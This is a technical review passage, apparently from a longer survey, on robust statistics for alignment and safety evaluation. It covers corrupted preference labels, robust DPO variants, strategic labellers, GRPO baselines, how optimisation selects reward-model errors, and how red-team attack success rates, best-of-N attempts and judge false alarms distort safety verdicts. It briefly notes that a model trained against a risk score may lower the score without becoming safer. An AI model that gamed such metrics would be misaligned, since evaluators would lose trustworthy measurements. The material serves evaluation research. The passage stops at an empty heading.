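Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on the HH dataset after swapping a random share of the labels. Wu measured the average gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers, and how often the preferred answer scored higher.

Swapping 16.3% of labels halved the reward gap for DeBERTa, and swapping 32.6% halved it for Gemma. Swapping the first 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that a developer would probably not notice.

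A short calculation explains much of this. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a fifth of the labels are flipped at random. Then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the labels favor A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 90% preference gives a reward gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and a 74% preference gives 1.05. The flips roughly halve the gap, but A still scores higher, so with plenty of data the accuracy stays the same.

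Halving the reward gap is therefore less serious than it sounds, because the best of 100 answers would still be the best if every reward shrank by half. But the reward would be weaker relative to the penalty for leaving the original model, and any other errors in the reward would matter more. Wu found that the reward depended more on an answer's length as corruption increased, with the correlation rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped.

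Which labels are wrong also matters. When Wu swapped 30% of labels on the closest pairs, the signal almost disappeared in both models, but swapping the same number on the clearest pairs left it largely intact. This counts against Hölder-DPO, which is best at finding flipped labels on clear pairs, where they do less damage.

Natural errors may also be concentrated on close pairs. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared answers, and on some trials the next page showed the answer they had rejected as though they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of 200 such swaps. Language models given the same test were more likely to accept a swap if their original preference was weak. Annotation websites don't normally swap people's choices, so the experiment doesn't measure how often labels are wrong in practice.

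Corruption can also affect many examples and go unnoticed for months. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, the dataset of GPT-4 ratings used in the RoPoLL experiments. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. The bug was found only through manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

### Preparing for different users

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) guards against a bounded shift. Its Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) minimises the highest average loss over all distributions within a distance ρ of the training data. The practical version uses the 2-Wasserstein distance (W2).

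A computer stores each example as a list of numbers, so an adversary can move example i by a small amount δᵢ. This changes the loss by about gᵢ · δᵢ, where the gradient gᵢ shows how fast the loss changes in each direction. The adversary wants the average of gᵢ · δᵢ to be as large as possible, but the average squared movement can't exceed ρ². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the best attack moves every example along its gradient, by a distance proportional to the gradient's size. The worst average loss is then about

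average loss + ρ × √(average of |gᵢ|²)

WDPO minimises this sum. If four examples have gradients of size 1, 1, 1 and 5, the square root is 2.65, and a budget of 0.1 adds 0.26 to the loss. The extra term penalises a model whose preferences change sharply when the text changes slightly. The formula is an approximation for small ρ. Xu and colleagues use it because finding the exact worst case is impractical for a large model.

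They also tested KLDPO, which reweights examples instead of moving them. Each example gets a weight proportional to e^(loss/τ), so a smaller τ puts more weight on the examples with the highest loss.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses total variation distance instead. Its limit, ε, is a share of the total weight. In each batch, the adversary moves up to ε of the weight from the examples with the lowest losses to the one with the highest. With the ten losses above and ε = 0.1, this gives an average of 3.0. The adversary isn't allowed to add new examples, because one could have an enormous loss and make the worst case meaningless.

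Mandal and colleagues trained versions of Gemma-2B on one collection of preferences and tested them on others. The numbers are accuracies in per cent.

| ε | Reward model on RewardBench | DPO on MT-Bench | DPO on HHH Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 72.3 | 61.1 | 69.2 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 61.9 | 68.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 62.5 | 69.0 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 64.4 | 68.5 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 63.5 | 70.6 |
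| 1.0 | 46.4 | 62.5 | 64.5 |

The reward model's best gain, 0.6 points, is about the size of its standard error. The gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, while accuracy on the hardest chat questions fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. The reward model collapsed with larger values of ε, which isn't surprising because at ε = 1 only the worst example in each batch counts.

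DPO gained more and tolerated a larger ε, but its accuracy on test data from the training collection also rose, from 60.9% to 64.5% at ε = 1. Some of the improvement may therefore come from concentrating on difficult examples rather than from robustness to different users.

WDPO's results are mixed too. Xu and colleagues measured how well models followed instructions in a test called IFEval:

| Model | DPO | WDPO | KLDPO |
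|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 48% | 49–52% | 53–56% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 55% | 62% | 74% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62% | Not tested | 72–75% |

The ranges cover different settings of ρ and τ. Xu and colleagues lacked the computing power to run WDPO on the largest model. KLDPO looks better here, but on that model it lowered accuracy on a test of multi-step reasoning from 44% to 34–36%.

In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) compared the methods again after changing the topic mix, prompt wording and preferences all at once. On Qwen-2.5-0.5B, WDPO raised average accuracy from 82.6% to 84.2%. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, it scored 86.7%, slightly below DPO's 87.4%.

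WDPO may also need more data. The known upper limit on its estimation error shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's shrinks as n^(−1/2). Halving the limit takes 16 times as many comparisons for WDPO and 4 times as many for DPO. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could close this gap.

### When hedging amplifies mistakes

A preference label has only two values, so on labels alone the Wasserstein and total variation distances are equal, as they are for pass/fail scores. Jian and Yang use this to hedge against a fraction ε of flipped labels. Writing L(m) for the DPO loss −log σ(m), their worst case for a positive margin simplifies to

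(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m)

One of the variants that Fujisawa and colleagues examine, R-DPO, uses almost the same formula for cleaning:

[(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.1, the hedged loss is lowest at a margin of ln 9, where the model is 90% sure, so training discourages it from becoming more confident than that. The minus sign in the cleaning formula reverses this by subtracting the average effect of random flips. The resulting loss equals, on average, the loss on the correct labels, so the model can become as confident as those labels justify.

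Jian and Yang tested both by flipping labels in the training data. R-DPO did best when the flips were random, which is the case it assumes. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest margins, Jian and Yang's full method, which also hedges against changes in prompts and topics, did best at high rates of corruption.

Hedging by reweighting is riskier, because flipped labels often have the highest losses and so get the most extra weight. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies this problem for agents trained to improve their worst outcomes instead of their average outcome. If training targets the worst tenth of outcomes, each one can count ten times as much as usual, and so can any error in its reward. In the paper's bound on lost performance, moving from the average to the worst tenth multiplies the part due to sampling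 error by about 3.2, but the part due to flipped labels by 10.

Their algorithm therefore limits the effect of flipped labels first, then plans for the worst outcomes. Before it receives a label, it reduces the weight of any comparison that involves features it has little data on, since a flipped label would do the most damage there. The guarantee requires a known limit on the number of flipped labels and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The order makes sense more generally, because a developer who plans for the worst outcomes before reducing the effect of incorrect labels trains hardest on those labels.

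### Labellers who lie to get their way

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) consider labellers who misreport their preferences to influence the model. Each of k labellers values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and the developer wants to maximise the labellers' average reward.

In one of their examples, the first labeller cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2, so their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Answer A has 0.5 of each feature, while answer B has 0.75 of feature 1 and none of feature 2. With honest reports, A has a total reward of 1 and B has 0.75, so A wins. If the first labeller claims weights of (1, −1), A's total drops to 0.5 and B wins. The lie raises the first labeller's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75.

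If just one of k labellers lies, an existing method that maximises average reward can perform almost arbitrarily badly. But a method under which no labeller can gain by lying can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average reward. The proof relies on the classic theorem that if no voter can gain by lying, a voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or choose between only two fixed options.

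Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the model can adjust the average level of each feature independently. The two answers in the example violate this, since more of feature 1 means less of feature 2. Their method is called the pessimistic median:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights separately from that person's comparisons.
2. Put a confidence region around each estimate.
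3. Consider every combination of weights from these regions, and take the median for each feature.
4. Choose the model behaviour with the best worst-case reward over all these medians.

The median discourages lying because exaggeration doesn't move it. Suppose five labellers give humour weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The median is 1, so training adds humour. The labeller at −2 could claim −100 without changing the median. They could only move it by claiming a weight above 1, which would raise it further from what they want.

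Labellers still have a small incentive to lie because the weights are estimates. If the comparisons cover the features well, the gain from lying is at most of order √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller.

If everyone is honest, the method's loss compared with the best behaviour is at most of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n). With d = 10 features, k = 100 labellers and n = 10,000 comparisons from each, the two terms are about 0.32 and 3.2, ignoring constants. Reducing the second term to 0.32 would take a million comparisons per labeller. The actual loss may be much smaller than this bound, but the factor of k makes the guarantee much weaker in exchange for protection that isn't needed when labellers are honest.

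The √(d/k) part comes from using a median when the goal is an average. It can shrink to zero only if the median of people's weights equals their mean. If 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of 0 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the median is 0 and the mean is 0.4, however many labellers take part.

The median also gives labellers a reason to misreport if they want as much influence as possible over the combined result. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) studies such labellers when they give feedback repeatedly. Under a median rule, they report whatever is likely to be the median. They all end up giving the same number, which need not match what any of them believes, and the loss compared with following the best labeller grows in proportion to the number of rounds T.

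Hao and Duan instead weight labellers by accuracy. After each round, users reveal which answer they prefer, and each labeller's weight falls in proportion to the squared error of their prediction. A labeller who thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being preferred minimises their expected squared error by reporting 70%, so they have an incentive to be honest. The total loss then grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. But the method needs users to reveal their preferences reliably after each round, and Hao and Duan tested it only on synthetic labellers.

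### Median baselines in group-relative training

Robust averages can also be used later, when training turns rewards into updates. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a model writes several answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

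*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) analyses what happens when one answer's reward is far too high. That answer's advantage can't exceed √(G − 1) in a group of G answers, because the false reward also inflates the standard deviation. But the advantages of the other answers all converge on −1/√(G − 1). In a group of eight, the answer with the false reward gets about 2.65 and the other seven each get about −0.38, so training no longer distinguishes the good answers from the bad ones among those seven.

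*MC-GRPO* (2026) replaces the mean with the median, mainly for small groups, where one high reward can turn a better-than-usual answer's advantage negative. It also replaces the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. Here is the arithmetic for five answers, the last of which has a false reward:

| Reward | Advantage with mean and standard deviation | Advantage with median and median absolute deviation |
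|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.64 | −2 |
| 0.3 | −0.54 | −1 |
| 0.4 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.36 | 1 |
| 3.0 | 1.99 | 26 |

The median restores the differences among the four sound answers and gives the answer with a reward of 0.5 a positive advantage. But the false reward's advantage rises from 2 to 26, because the robust measure of spread doesn't shrink it as the standard deviation did. A median baseline therefore needs a separate cap on advantages, or a single false reward could dominate the update.

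Discarding the highest reward would prevent this, but it could also discard the most useful answer. If a model solves a hard problem once in eight attempts, and the reward is 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise, the solution has an advantage of 2.65, the same as the false reward in the group of eight. Trimming suits Maity and Mitra's setting better, because they estimate the average reward of an action the agent repeats many times.

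### Why optimisation selects errors

The guarantees for robust averages assume that the fraction ε or the budget ρ describes the outputs that matter. Optimisation undermines this assumption because it favours outputs with high rewards, including those whose rewards are high only by mistake.

Suppose a reward model wrongly gives the top reward to 1% of outputs, and no sound output gets it. If a developer generates 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, the kept output will be one of these errors with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The contaminated fraction ε is therefore 1% among all outputs but about 63% among kept outputs, which is above the median's breakdown point of 50%.

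Selecting for high reward also magnifies bounded shifts. Suppose 100 outputs are equally good and their rewards have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-reward output will be overrated by about 2.5 points on average. If a W1 budget of 1 point is concentrated on one output in 100, that output can be overrated by 100 points and will almost certainly have the highest reward whenever it appears.

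Training can go further than picking the best of 100, because the model learns to produce whatever gets a high reward. The penalty for moving away from the original model limits this. Xu and colleagues give the standard formula for the best policy under this penalty, which multiplies each output's original probability by e^(reward/β), where β sets the penalty's strength, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose 1% of outputs falsely receive a reward 1 point higher than all the others. Their share rises to 2.7% with β = 1 and to 99.6% with β = 0.1.

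Wu's results show how selection can hide the problem. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 answers and had the corrupted reward models choose the best of up to 64. A reward model trained on the original labels then judged the choices. When half the labels had been swapped, choosing from more answers brought no improvement according to the judge, but the corrupted model's own scores kept rising. They rose because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of 8, even if the scores don't track quality. The judge was also trained on the HH labels, so it probably shares any errors in the original data.

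Taking the median of several reward models helps if their errors are independent. If three models each give a false top reward to 1% of outputs, their median does so for only 0.03%. When choosing the best of 100 outputs, there is about a 3% chance that at least one of them has a false top median reward. With 10,000 outputs, the chance rises to 95%. But reward models trained on the same preferences will share many errors, as panels of judges do.

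A developer who wants to know whether a reward is safe to optimise should therefore check the outputs that optimisation selects. In the example with 1% false rewards, a random sample of 200 outputs would contain about 2 errors, while taking the highest-reward output from each of 200 groups of 100 would give about 127.

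## Should extreme red-team results be trimmed?

Robust averages treat extreme values as likely errors, but red teams look for extreme values, and a single one may be the most important result of a test.

Suppose testers try 100 times to get harmful help from each of two models, and a judge grades every answer from 0 (harmless) to 10 (fully harmful). Model A gets 0 on 96 attempts and 10 on the other four. Model B gets 1 on all 100, perhaps because it always gives some vague background before refusing.

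| Summary | Model A | Model B | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 | 1 | A |
| Median | 0 | 1 | A |
| Trimmed mean (α = 5%) | 0 | 1 | A |
| Maximum | 10 | 1 | B |

Trimming discards the five highest grades, including all four of A's failures, just as it removed rare failures from pass/fail records. A model that never failed would have the same trimmed mean as A.

The mean keeps the failures but treats a 10 as ten times as bad as a 1. Since A has four 10s and B has a hundred 1s, A is the more dangerous model if one 10 does more than 25 times as much harm as one 1. That is easy to believe if a 10 means working instructions for a weapon, but if it means very rude language, the mean may rank the models correctly.

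The maximum has a different weakness because it can only rise as testers make more attempts. A model that gives a fully harmful answer 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of giving none in 100 attempts, so B's record doesn't prove B is safe. If the testers had tried B 1,000 times and A only 100 times, comparing their maxima would be unfair to B.

### What success rates can compare

Red teams often report an attack success rate instead of grades. If only a 10 counts as a success, the rate is 4% for A and 0% for B, so it still reflects A's failures. But rates from different tests may not measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing two rates makes sense only if the quantities they are meant to measure are comparable and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

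Unequal numbers of attempts are a common problem, because many studies count a harmful request as a success if any attempt at it works. In one published comparison, one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%, but the first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 tries.

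Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each. Under one sampling setting, 83% of the requests got at least one answer that the judge counted as harmful. An earlier study of the same requests reported 31% for single answers and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods with about 50 tries. Much of that method's apparent advantage may therefore have come from the extra tries, although the two studies used different judges.

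An attack's success rate on single attempts doesn't determine its success rate over repeated attempts. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 20% of single attempts. One always answers the same fifth of the requests and never answers the rest, while the other has a 20% chance of answering any request on each attempt. After 49 attempts at each request, the first model has answered 20% of the requests at least once, and the second has answered almost all of them.

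Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a reversal of this kind. One attack method did worse than another on single attempts but better by 15 attempts. They also predict success rates for large numbers of attempts from smaller tests. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. If the success rate after n attempts is R, the rate after N attempts is then about

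1 − (1 − R)(n/N)^s

The exponent s is small when many requests have almost no chance of success. If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and s is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000. In experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts using data from 100 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran experiments on hijacking AI agents and now suggests testing repeated attempts. It also suggests looking at the results for each task, because an overall success rate can hide a task on which attacks usually succeed.

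The choice of requests also affects what a success rate measures. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests about political activities in the set of 160 and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly acceptable. A high success rate on these requests partly measures the model's willingness to answer ordinary questions.

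Finally, judges make mistakes, and their error rates can differ between models. If a model's true rate is p, the expected reported rate is

(share of harmful answers caught) × p + (share of harmless answers flagged) × (1 − p)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both produce harmful answers half the time, with a judge that classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The reported rates of harmful answers are nevertheless 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second model.

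Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. In one published result, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ChatGPT as the judge gave 64% and 36%.

Human checks have found that some judges understate the share of harmful answers and others overstate it. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a judge missed 26 harmful answers in a sample of 270 and wrongly flagged 10 harmless ones, so it understated the harmful share by about 6 percentage points. In *SARSteer* (2025), a judge missed 3 harmful answers in a sample of 500 and wrongly flagged 43 harmless ones, so it overstated the share by 8 points. If both studies reported a rate of 40%, the true rate could be about 46% in the first and 32% in the second.

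Success rates are therefore most useful when the models being compared were tested with the same requests and the same number of attempts, and when the judge's errors have been measured separately for each model.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test

A failure too rare to show up in a test can still be almost certain to happen in use. If each query independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

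| Queries | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

If the failures all come from one rare event, such as a faulty update, the chance of seeing any is lower than if they were independent, but many may occur together.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast such failures from the most extreme results of a smaller test. They use each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour in question. A query can have a measurable elicitation probability even if its first hundred answers are harmless. The method has four steps:

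1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer directly.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the riskiest 1 in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

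Suppose the query at the top 1% has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the one at the top 0.1% has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the query is ten times rarer. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent keeps halving, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the top 0.01% and 10⁻¹ for the top 0.001%. We could then test 1,000 queries, find that none had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, and still forecast that 100,000 queries would include one with a 1 in 10 chance.

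The ten highest scores are exactly what trimming would remove. With 1,000 queries, 5% trimming discards those ten and the next forty.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast from the ten highest scores was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a forecast based on the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. Their average errors were 1.7 and 2.4 orders of magnitude, respectively.

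The better method was within one order of magnitude of the truth in 72% of cases. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the forecast errors also have a heavy tail.

The same line can also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

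This can be high even if no single query is very risky, as in the example with 50,000 queries.

Estimating small elicitation probabilities by sampling directly from a model takes many answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number needed by importance sampling. They sample from a less safe version of the model, where harmful answers are more common, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe version.

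Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers sampled directly from the original model would have about a 5% chance of including a harmful one. In the paper's experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for similar accuracy, though it requires access to the model's weights.

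They also sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few answers per request, but the order reversed after about 1,000. These are small open models, so the results don't show how often the strongest current models fail. In addition, an automated judge decided what counted as harmful, so with 10,000 answers per request even rare false alarms could inflate the last column.

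Ordinary rewording could change a request's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst case among new wordings from the wordings they had tested. But they split the wordings at random, so versions of the same request were probably in both groups, which makes prediction easier than for entirely new requests.

A forecast can fail badly if the test lacks a rare kind of request that users will make. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method of Jones and colleagues to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one of the paper's artificial tests, the riskiest kind of prompt made up 0.32% of the total. A deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least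 one of these, but a test set of 44 usually contained none, and a line fitted to the scores of ordinary prompts can't predict how the model will respond to a kind that is missing.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that its highest risk scores follow a line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model guards a password. A gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

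### A median that hid a tail

A median can hide a change that affects nearly half of the results. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, used 100 simulated epidemics to compare the base Llama-3.1-70B model with a version trained further to follow instructions. Each model saw the growing phase of an epidemic and forecast new infections up to 210 steps ahead, by which time an intervention had made cases fall. The error score, which has no upper limit, measures how far a range of forecasts lies from the outcome.

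| Average of the errors | Base model | Instruction-trained model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 190 | 230 | 1.19 |
| Trimmed mean (α = 10%) | 3,100 | 1.1 million | 360 |
| Mean | 26,000 | 1.3 × 10²² | 5.2 × 10¹⁷ |

For 41% of the epidemics, the instruction-trained version's error was more than ten times the base model's. The median hardly changed because it doesn't depend on how large the errors in the upper half are.

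The mean isn't much more informative, since a few absurd forecasts determine it. No epidemic can infect 10²² people, and capping forecasts at population size would have removed the worst of them. Merrill and colleagues use the trimmed mean for their main comparison, but the 41% is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on how absurd the worst forecasts were.

On a control set with steady growth and no crash, all three ratios were between 1.16 and 1.21, and no series got more than ten times worse. Comparing several averages is therefore an easy way to check for a hidden tail. If they disagree as much as in the table, someone should look at the individual results.

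Turning results into yes-or-no outcomes can hide a tail too. Merrill and colleagues also had 28 models forecast strategy-game quantities that often fell as well as rose. At the longest horizon, more capable models had larger errors on the unbounded score (rank correlation −0.50 between capability and accuracy). When the researchers converted the same forecasts into probabilities of passing a threshold, more capable models did better (+0.50).

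### When the judge invents the extremes

The extreme results discussed so far have been genuine, but in red-teaming they often aren't. *Agentic Security* (2026) found that most of the many successful attacks its software had reported were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Keyword-based judges of this kind catch about 90% of harmful answers, but they also flag about 30% of harmless ones. The safer the model, the smaller the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. By Bayes' rule, that share is 43% if 20% of attempts succeed, but only 3% if 1% do.

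Language models can be poor judges as well. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed 6,642 outputs that a judge had flagged as harmful and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs.) In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, however, 94% of flagged answers were harmful. A fixed amount of trimming would discard the highest results in both studies, although most of them were false in the first and genuine in the second.

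The paper also tested four other judges on a balanced set of these outputs, and they did only slightly better than chance. They might do better across all outputs, because this set contained only outputs the first judge had flagged, which left out the many plain refusals that most judges classify correctly.

Maxima are very sensitive to false alarms. One attack method in the paper made up to 10,000 attempts at each request. If a judge wrongly flags just 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 answers is over 99.99%, so a safe model would appear to fail on almost every request. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

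The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged answers that are genuine. This corrects too much if a request has several flagged answers, because only one needs to be genuine. If each flagged answer independently has a 22% chance of being genuine, at least one in a set of ten will be genuine 92% of the time. False alarms on the same request probably have a common cause, though, so the real figure would be lower. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

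False alarms can also ruin a tail forecast. In the earlier example with 1,000 queries, the riskiest query had an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the forecast for 100,000 queries was 1 in 10. Suppose the judge misgrades the answers to that query and reports a probability of one half. If the other nine scores lie exactly on the line, refitting the line to all ten by least squares raises the forecast to over 99.9%.

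### Rechecking instead of trimming

Trimming discards extreme results before anyone has checked whether they are genuine. A typical red-team test produces few enough of them to read, and a person could check model A's four answers in minutes. If all four are harmful, A has a measured failure rate of 4%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 9.9%, and its developer has four examples to study. If all four are false alarms, A looks safer than B by every summary in the table, including the maximum.

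Even one confirmed failure is useful, because it proves the model can behave that way. Chouldechova and colleagues note that much red-teaming aims only to find such examples, and their objections to comparing rates don't apply to that work.

Larger tests take more work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled 2,370 outputs in-house and paid others to label 4,272. It didn't check the outputs that the judge had passed as harmless, because there were too many and nearly all were expected to be harmless.

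Rechecking only the flagged answers can lower a failure rate but not raise it. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 50 are harmful, and a judge flags 30 of the harmful answers and 100 harmless ones.

| Stage | Failures counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 130 | 1.3% |
| After rechecking the flagged answers | 30 | 0.3% |
| Truth | 50 | 0.5% |

Rechecking brings the rate closer to the truth but leaves it too low instead of too high. It can also make comparisons between models misleading. If the judge catches 45 of another model's 50 harmful answers, that model will appear 50% more dangerous even though both are equally dangerous.

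Someone also has to check a random sample of unflagged answers to estimate how many failures the judge missed. The estimated total is the number of failures confirmed among flagged answers, plus the number of unflagged answers multiplied by the share of the sample found harmful.

This estimate is imprecise when failures are rare. In the example, 20 of the 9,870 unflagged answers are harmful, so a sample of 500 contains about one on average and has a 36% chance of containing none. In that case, the reviewers can say with 95% confidence only that the judge missed fewer than about 60 harmful answers, twice the number they confirmed.

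*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) had this problem when it checked automated scanners of agents' transcripts. For each benchmark, the researchers aimed to review 25 transcripts that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it hadn't. They still struggled to find the 100 confirmed violations they wanted, and their estimates of how many violations the scanners caught had wide confidence intervals.

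A second judge that works differently could narrow the search, if people also read the answers that it ranks as most harmful but the first judge passed. This won't catch harm that both judges miss, and human reviewers can miss it too. The answers that the judge missed in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* involved subtle harm, and the two experts who checked them sometimes disagreed.

Rechecking transcripts also can't reveal a failure that didn't happen during the test. If a model fails once in 10,000 attempts on average, 100 transcripts have a 99% chance of containing no failures.

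## How much can the assumption change a safety verdict?

Suppose a developer will release a model only if its failure rate is below 4%. Testers record failures in 3% of a very large number of attempts, but up to 2% of the results may be wrong. Whether the model passes depends on the kind of error the testers allow for.

### Three ranges from one record

Let q be the recorded failure rate and p the true one. In Huber's mixture, a share ε of the record consists of false results. If h is the failure rate among those, then

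q = (1 − ε)p + εh, so p = (q − εh)/(1 − ε).

The true rate is highest if every false result is a pass (h = 0), which gives 0.03/0.98, or 3.1%. It is lowest if every false result is a failure (h = 1), which gives 0.01/0.98, or 1.0%. The whole range is below 4%, so the model passes.

Under replacement corruption, the true rate is q + ε, or 5%, if the wrong verdicts are all missed failures, and q − ε, or 1%, if they are all false alarms. (As before, a W1 budget of 0.02 gives the same range for pass/fail results.)

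The record could also be entirely correct but incomplete as a guide to deployment, which calls for hedging rather than cleaning. If 2% of deployment cases are unlike anything in the test and always fail, the rate in deployment is

(1 − ε)q + ε = 0.98 × 3% + 2% = 4.9%.

| Assumption (ε = 2%) | Highest rate | Range | Below 4%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber's mixture | q/(1 − ε) | 1.0–3.1% | Yes |
| Replacement corruption | q + ε | 1–5% | Undecided |
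| Unfamiliar deployment cases | (1 − ε)q + ε | 2.9–4.9% | Undecided |

"Undecided" doesn't mean that the model failed. Someone has to decide in advance whether an undecided result blocks a release, and a developer who must show that a model is safe should say that it blocks the release.

The third assumption is harsh, since unfamiliar cases may not always fail. The rate stays below 4% if they fail less than 53% of the time. But the same formula applies to test results known to be unusable, such as corrupted logs, because each might have been a failure. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) uses ranges of this kind to choose between two treatments when some outcomes are missing or contaminated. Suppose two models fail on 3% and 5% of their usable results, and 2% of each model's results are unusable. The first model's true failure rate lies between 2.94%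 and 4.94%, and the second's lies between 4.90% and 6.90%. The ranges overlap slightly, so even a 2-point lead doesn't prove that the first model is safer.

The ranges for the mixture and for replacement use the formulas given earlier from Horowitz and Manski's paper, published as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995). They call the mixture case contaminated sampling and the replacement case corrupted sampling. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that only contaminated sampling assumes errors are independent of the true results.

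Horowitz and Manski applied both assumptions to US household incomes in 1989. Official figures put 51.5% of households below $30,000, but up to 12.1% of households had not fully reported their income, and the Census Bureau had filled in the gaps with estimates. If non-response was unrelated to income, the true share was between 44.8% and 58.6%. If non-response could depend on income, the true share could be anywhere between 39.4% and 63.6%.

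### How much error overturns the verdict

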